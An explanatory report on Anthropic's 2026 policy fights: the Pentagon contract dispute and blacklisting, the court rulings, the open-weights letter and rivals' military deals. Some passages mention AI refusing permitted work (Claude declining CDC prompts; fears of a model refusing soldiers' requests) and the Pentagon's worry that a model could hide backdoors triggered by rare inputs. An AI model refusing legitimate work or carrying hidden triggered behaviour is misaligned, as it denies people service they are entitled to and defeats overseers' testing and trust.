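# Anthropic as the outlier in the AI policy disputes of 2026

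## What does it mean to call Anthropic the outlier?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company whose main product is Claude, a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, with access to tools, carry out tasks on its own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, writes and speaks in public about AI's dangers. The company's closest rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. All three are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models.

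During 2026 Anthropic fought the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in two courts after a dispute over the military use of Claude. In June it switched off two of its newest models for nearly three weeks because of a government order. In July it did not sign an industry letter that OpenAI and Google signed. By then investors had valued it above any other startup in the world. On July 29 two news outlets, Axios and The Next Web, used these facts to argue that Anthropic stood alone in nearly every fight over AI policy, that it was still winning commercially, and that the same traits explained both.

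### Closed models and open weights

Several of the disputes concern how a company lets people use its model. A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it responds. Anthropic keeps Claude's file private and sells access to the model. This makes Claude a closed model, meaning that people can use it only through its maker's service, and the maker can monitor its use or withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

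A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes could use an open-weight model or a closed one. With an open-weight model, its technicians download the weights once, install them on the hospital's own computers and can train the model further on the hospital's records. The notes never leave the building, and nobody charges per summary. The developer cannot see what the hospital does with the model or take it back. With a closed model, the hospital sends each note to a service run by the developer or a partner, and pays for the use. The developer can refuse a request, switch to a newer model or shut the service down.

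In June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. No developer could suspend a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's machines. Both sides of the open-weights dispute accept this, but they disagree about what follows from it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Anthropic did not sign, grants that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and Amodei makes the same point in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*.

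The Pentagon's copies of Claude are an exception to the definition. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic therefore had only its contract to limit military use, in the dispute where it most wanted control over how people used Claude.

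Anthropic's two main rivals, OpenAI and Google, also depend on selling closed models, and both signed the letter defending open weights.

### The argument of July 29

In *Anthropic's lonely island*, Axios described four disputes. On military use, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a fight over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had just said that no AI company was "more hostile to the warfighter". On safeguards, no lab had pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic had backed state laws and proposed a regulator, modeled on the federal aviation authority, to screen advanced models before release. Yet when the White House raised a security vulnerability in the summer, Anthropic disputed its severity, and according to Axios, that response triggered the order that took the two models offline.

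Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter on open weights. The fourth dispute concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic had accused Chinese labs of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Critics answered that distillation is a standard part of AI development, and that a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books was in a poor position to complain.

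The Next Web's article *Anthropic is alone in every AI policy fight. It's winning anyway* credited Axios and followed the same list, so the two articles should count as one source. Both outlets also reported an exception. Anthropic had joined more than 1,100 employees of rival labs in a petition asking Washington to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

In August, Bokhari (2026) published a hostile version in *The American Conservative*, titled *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*. He attributed Anthropic's isolation to a refusal to embrace openness and competition, whereas Axios had attributed it to caution and a refusal to bend. Both describe the same isolation but explain it differently, which is a reason to establish exactly what it consists of before explaining it.

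### Timeline, January to November 2026

The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the events up to March 26 as undisputed facts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the docket, gives the dates of the separate case in Washington.

- January 9: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026).
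- February 24: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.
- February 26: Amodei publicly refuses.
- February 27: President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems on national security grounds.
- March 4: Anthropic receives the formal letter of designation, dated March 3.
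- March 9: Anthropic sues in California and in Washington.
- March 26: The California court blocks the government's measures for the time being.
- April 7: Anthropic announces a project that puts its new Mythos model to work on defensive cybersecurity.
- April 8: The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation before it.
- May: Anthropic reaches a valuation of $965 billion, ahead of OpenAI.
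- June 5: Trump issues a memorandum on ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use.
- June 12: The government applies export controls (limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons) to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both.
- June 30: The government lifts the controls, and access returns the next day.
- July 24: Nvidia and 24 other organisations publish the open-weights letter.
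- July 27: Amodei publishes Anthropic's position on open weights.
- July 28: Employees of frontier AI companies publish the petition on pacing.
- July 29: Axios and The Next Web publish their articles.
- August 27: The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- September 25: The appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon.
- October 13: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.
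- November 19: Anthropic's shares start trading, after what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

### Three meanings of "outlier"

A company can be an outlier because it holds a different position from its peers, because it refuses to join them in something, or because the government punishes it. Axios switched freely between these meanings. Each requires different evidence, and a company can be an outlier in one sense but not the others.

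We can tell whether Anthropic held a different position by comparing its stated views with those of its rivals. Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), called it the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier. But Amodei described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and thought there was close to a consensus on his own remedy, mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. He has an interest in sounding reasonable, and we can only check whether that consensus exists from his rivals' own statements. Still, Axios conceded that Anthropic and OpenAI were not always far apart "intellectually or commercially", and that Anthropic was just more willing to be confrontational. If so, some of the apparent difference of opinion came from Anthropic's manner.

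Refusal to sign a letter is easier to see, but it is one choice on one date, and its meaning depends on what other companies do. When the open-weights letter came out on Friday, July 24, OpenAI and Google hadn't signed it either, and Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Anthropic had done nothing in between, but by Monday it was the most prominent holdout, as Axios put it in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

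In the contract dispute, Anthropic also refused a term, but one that each supplier negotiates separately. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. He was a customer in the middle of a negotiation, so his remark is weak evidence of what the other vendors believed. A company may accept a clause because it agrees with it, wants the contract, or expects to protect itself by some other means.

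Punishment is the least reliable guide to where a company stands, because it depends on the officials as much as on the company. The California district court concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and that this was unlawful retaliation. The appeals court in Washington, reviewing a designation under a different statute, found that Hegseth had violated neither that statute nor the Constitution. Reuters, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The ruling may not be final. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

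The government was also divided in its views and treatment of Anthropic. On March 4, the day the formal letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency began deploying the model around the same time, according to news reports cited by the California court.

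Other labs faced some of the same pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This was a request, which is milder than an order, but it makes the June shutdown look less like a dispute with one company. The presidential memorandum of June 5 also applied to companies other than Anthropic. According to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it ordered the termination of government contracts with any AI company that wishes to limit how the government uses its products. Any supplier that took Anthropic's position therefore risked losing its government contracts.

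Sorted this way, the four disputes differ. Military use involved a refusal and a punishment. Open weights involved a refusal and a difference of position whose size is open to argument. Under safeguards, Axios had grouped a position (support for regulation) with a government action (the export controls), though the two may have been unrelated. The word "outlier" hardly fits the distillation dispute. Critics disputed Anthropic's account of the practice, but Trump administration officials had also accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models, so Anthropic had the government on its side. Much of the criticism was about whether Anthropic was entitled to complain, given its own history with pirated books.

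The petition on pacing also complicates the description of Anthropic as the outlier, because individuals signed it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, counted 1,324 employees of frontier companies who had signed by August 2, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic can be the only company to sign something even when many people at its rivals share its main worry.

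### One cause for isolation and success?

The last and boldest claim in the argument is that the qualities isolating Anthropic also "helped establish its lead in the first place", as Axios put it. The Next Web also connected the two. As evidence of the lead, both outlets cited high scores on independent benchmarks, business customers who kept paying premium prices, and the May valuation. These are good signs that Anthropic was doing well, but they don't show why. Neither outlet cited a customer who had chosen Claude because Anthropic turned down the Pentagon.

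Three months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains* (2026) had offered a plainer explanation, reporting that the company's revenue had tripled that year to $30 billion because of its coding tools. Programmers can like a coding tool without knowing or caring what its maker thinks about autonomous weapons. Caution could still have made the tools better or attracted the engineers who built them, but someone would have to show that it did.

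The "most valuable startup" ranking covered only privately held companies, so it left out Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, all of which signed the open-weights letter. It also describes only the summer of 2026, because Anthropic stopped being a private company in November.

But some evidence suggests that the clash with the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business. After the measures of February and March, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with the company. In the spring, Anthropic's lawyers told the California district court that the full set of restrictions, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses high because it was suing over them, and the court's March order held off much of the damage.

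## What did Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about?

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, well before the dispute. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed these among the undisputed facts in its August 2026 ruling. It added that the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance.

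Anthropic's rivals had signed similar agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used contract papers released after a freedom of information lawsuit to show that Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed in the same month for up to the same sum. Each company agreed to build prototypes for purposes that ranged from logistics to "warfighting". But Anthropic, which became known for refusing the military, had gone further into military work than any of its competitors. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon had authorised for classified work, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

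### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was much looser than the public one. It let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence, and carry out offensive cyber operations (attacks on an opponent's computer systems). It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it had from the start.

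In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans, and the rest of the dispute was about them.

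The weapons restriction covered systems that select and attack a target with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and said fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence, but he thought today's models were too unreliable for them. A language model sometimes behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and the risk grows when it acts without supervision. An analyst may catch the mistake if a model misreads a document, but people could die if it misidentifies a target and no human is checking. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The restriction could therefore end in principle, once models improved and the military had proper oversight.

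Amodei wanted the surveillance restriction mainly because of what the law allows. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record shows little, but a capable AI model can automatically combine the records of millions of people into a picture of each person's life, which would once have taken an impossible number of analysts. Amodei also had a technical concern, and told the Pentagon by email that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

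The surveillance restriction and the "all lawful uses" clause both ruled out illegal surveillance, so they differed only over surveillance that was legal. According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), Amodei told the Pentagon that the problem was that American law permits domestic surveillance. If the law had already forbidden everything he feared, Anthropic could have signed the clause and lost nothing.

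Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so it could enforce the two restrictions only by contract. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach by the Pentagon only if someone told it.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that the president and Congress, whom Americans elect, have the right to set limits on surveillance and the use of force, and that Anthropic, which nobody elected, does not. Military commanders are accountable for staying within those limits. If one supplier could add its own limits to the law, every other supplier could too, and soldiers would have to fight under rules that several companies had written and could rewrite when their contracts came up for renewal. Emil Michael, the under secretary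 who negotiated with Amodei, warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). Someone who shares all of Amodei's worries about surveillance could still think that Congress should deal with them.

The Pentagon also had a practical objection. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." In the exchange, which took place in early December 2025, Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them, and asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would prevent this use. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that officials should check with Anthropic during the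 attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence. Michael later gave a similar account in a court declaration, stating that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception.

Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit. But Michael has a point even if Anthropic's version is right. Missile defence needed an exception that somebody had to think of beforehand, and the next emergency may be one nobody has foreseen. Amodei could reply that he had asked for limits on two broad kinds of use, not a say over particular operations. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should be involved in them.

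Michael's other worry was dependence on a single supplier. In January, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to their access. Ma reported that Michael said on a podcast he pictured the software failing or refusing a request in the next fight and putting American forces at risk. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael was right that relying on one supplier is dangerous, but the remedy is a second supplier, which the Pentagon could find whether or not Anthropic kept its restrictions.

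A model's training can also make it refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon had the same concern about other labs. It asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents obtained by The Intercept (2026).

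The Pentagon also said that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or of removing humans from targeting decisions. This can support either side. If it did not want the barred uses, the two restrictions would hardly have constrained it, and it could have written its assurance into the contract. But equally, Anthropic was risking its place in classified work to prevent something that nobody planned to do. I think the disagreement makes more sense as one about the future. Anthropic wanted limits that would still apply if the Pentagon's policy or officials changed, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to change its policy without asking a supplier.

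### From negotiation to blacklist

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. The talks went badly in January. On January 15, Amodei explained his proposals in detail and said they were based on how the models behave, not on "second-guessing" the military's expertise. Michael later replied that the restrictions were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons, which made a compromise based on missile defence unlikely.

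By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had made "any lawful use" the rule for all Pentagon AI contracts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to sabotage. He said other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He then gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

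Hegseth threatened Anthropic with an immediate supply-chain-risk designation if it refused, along with a ban on working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other federal agency. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. The Pentagon might have used it to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

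A supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, and after the Venezuela raid Michael feared roughly that about Anthropic. But the threatened remedies were inconsistent with each other. If Hegseth really believed Anthropic might sabotage its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been reckless. The threats make more sense as pressure on Anthropic to sign.

The Pentagon sent what it called its "best and final" offer before the deadline. Anthropic said the new wording made "virtually no progress" because it paired apparent concessions with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard them "at will" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). On February 26, Amodei published his refusal, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", though he said the Pentagon had the right to choose suppliers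 that shared its vision.

Michael responded on social media that Amodei was "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the US military. He also attacked Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains into the model, as an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". These posts shifted the dispute from contract terms to Amodei's character. They also contrasted with Michael's private emails, in which he was still trading drafts.

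At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation, saying that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

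Hegseth's post went far beyond ending Anthropic's contract. Amodei had already accepted that the Pentagon could do that, and the California district court later noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier. Under the post, a company that sold boots to the Pentagon and used Claude for its payroll would have had to give up one or the other. The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 covered only procurement for national security systems.

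The talks continued after that. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that Michael publicly announced there was no active negotiation the day after his "very close" email of March 4. Some people at Anthropic believed they had nearly reached a deal. They had reason to want this to be true, but Michael's email supports them and suggests that the two sides were closer on the wording than their public statements implied.

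### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon wanted each company to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes" in classified work too. By the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, a Pentagon official was saying that xAI had already agreed to this for Grok.

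Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Michael on February 25, the day after the ultimatum, and they had a rough framework for an agreement within a day, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, an AI news site. On February 26 Altman told his staff that OpenAI would push for the same limits on weapons and surveillance as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on the evening that Anthropic lost its place there.

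OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

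OpenAI's limits mostly followed existing law and policy. The Pentagon could not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these required human control, this clause imposed no limit. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published passage gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but not for "Department policy".

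OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It would provide its models only through the cloud, from data centres, and not install them on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI argued that this would rule out fully autonomous weapons, because they need a model on the device. It would also run its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect forbidden kinds of use), and keep "full discretion" over it. OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved too.

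The Decoder reported that Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it as inadequate. A model in a Virginia data centre can still make battlefield decisions if a network connects it to the weapons. That seems right to me as long as the connection holds, though a weapon that depends on a network is easier to interrupt. Anthropic's written bans were firmer and had fewer exceptions than OpenAI's, but Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed them, while OpenAI could watch for some violations.

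The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause was weak because it barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which left doubt about whether it covered records that anyone can buy. In a memo to staff quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman soon conceded that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal that Friday and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance with commercially acquired personal data. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

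The amendment covered the example Amodei had used to explain his refusal, and the Pentagon accepted it three days after blacklisting Anthropic. The new language still applied only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it did not address his worry that a model might collect more than its user intended. But that difference seems too small to have required the measures of February 27.

Amodei had been much ruder about OpenAI's deal in private. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, written within hours of the announcements and leaked on March 4, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". He wrote that OpenAI "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses". He also thought the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had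 supported AI regulation.

Amodei apologised the next day for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), a commentary that strongly favoured Anthropic's original stand, argued that OpenAI's later rewriting of its contract showed the memo had been accurate. The rewriting shows that the surveillance clause needed revision, but not that anyone lied. Amodei was also writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer.

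Google reached a classified agreement in late April, also for "all lawful use". Its terms were looser than OpenAI's because Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

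On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Associated Press' *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) noted Anthropic's absence. So OpenAI and Google, which said they had the same limits on weapons and surveillance as Anthropic, had accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. They disagreed with Anthropic about whether a contract needed a firm ban and how far to trust the Pentagon without one.

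### The June memorandum and the move away from Claude

On June 5 Trump turned parts of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told agencies to end contracts with companies that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, and to speed up buying models from several vendors.

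Crowell & Moring had summarised this as an order to end contracts with any company that wishes to limit government use, but the text is less direct. It mentions the power to prevent use but not usage policies like Anthropic's. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, separated two questions in the Anthropic dispute: who controls a deployed system, and what the government may lawfully do with it. The ban on disabling systems deals with the first, which was the smaller problem with Anthropic because the company could not disable Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. A lab that runs its own safety software in the cloud, as OpenAI said it would, seems closer to having the power that Trump wanted to remove.

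On surveillance, the memorandum forbids activities that are "unauthorized or unlawful", which does not address Amodei's concern about lawful surveillance. On weapons, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that OpenAI's contract cites. OpenAI's claim that its limits are fixed to the old version may therefore matter in practice.

Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Breaking Defense, a military news outlet, pointed out that this allowed a waiver for Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was already using. The administration was therefore shutting Anthropic out of military work while leaving itself a way to keep using the company's most capable model.

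The Pentagon kept replacing Claude through the summer. On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses in operations, had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported Michael's estimate and his claim that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster.

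Michael had reason to present the change as a success. The Next Web also reported that his financial disclosures had shown holdings in xAI, the maker of Grok. An official whom Vincent quoted anonymously was less enthusiastic about the Pentagon's AI tools. The official paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official's main complaint, though, was that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email.

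Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". That is a good reason to bring in OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not to remove Claude. His reason for the removal was still the one the Pentagon had given since the autumn of 2025, that it needed software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

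## Was the Pentagon entitled to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

Two federal courts disagreed on this question. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally. On September 25 the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon had acted legally. Both rulings can stand because Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic on March 3, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts.

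### The two statutes

In 2010 Congress was worried that attackers could get into military computer systems through the global trade in components. A factory abroad might hide malicious code in a part, and an American contractor might unknowingly build that part into a weapon. Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The law was aimed at the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying the law described such adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

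Congress passed a broader law in 2018, now 41 U.S.C. 4713, to protect the information technology that federal agencies buy. It covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. This wording was harder for Anthropic to contest, because the Pentagon did not have to show that the company was an adversary.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
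|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
| Written finding | exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available |
| Notice | to committees of Congress, with a discussion of the milder measures considered | to the supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision, or soon afterwards in urgent cases |
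| Court | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

The Pentagon's regulations add another step to the 2010 law. Senior officials must jointly recommend the exclusion and base their recommendation on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

A supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore needed two lawsuits, both of which it filed on March 9.

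### The Michael memorandum

Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael was still negotiating with Amodei when he wrote it.

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He repeated this in a court declaration on March 17, calling it "reasonably likely". But the government never rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model after supplying it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

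He also warned that Claude might drift, or "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. He seems to have misunderstood the technology. The parameters of a deployed Claude model stay fixed, and Anthropic cannot send out small updates as ordinary software makers do. It has to train a replacement model, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it.

The memorandum's most serious technical point was about backdoors, which in a language model are behaviours that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. Nobody can rule one out by reading a model's parameters, which is why Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party". By the summer this had become the main argument of the government, which said Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. Government lawyers argued at a July hearing, which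 Parloff live-blogged for the legal publication Lawfare, that Claude might have "undisclosed guardrails".

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, with prompts that resemble real tasks. Such tests could miss a behaviour that only a rare input triggers, so the fear of hidden behaviour is reasonable in principle. But the government offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. It had said it was auditing the Claude software it already used, and did not claim to have found anything malicious. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its argument applied equally to the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that the Pentagon was buying instead.

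The rest of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", a claim he later traced to the disputed December conversation about missile defence. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He identified no attempt to stop that use, and the record did not show whether the executive who asked was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job.

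Michael's remaining complaints were that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, which he called an "operational veto", and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He argued that the contract terms alone met the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The remark about the press weakened the Pentagon's case, because the Constitution protects companies that criticise the government.

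### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, first ruled on March 26. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* blocked three government actions while the case continued: Trump's instruction to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under the 2010 law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers.

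By then the government's lawyers had taken a much narrower position than Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a note by the law firm Wiley, they told the court that contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told the contractor not to. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and the lawyers would not agree to an order against it.

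Lin issued a final judgment on August 27. She decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed, and she ruled for Anthropic on retaliation, due process and the limits of the 2010 law.

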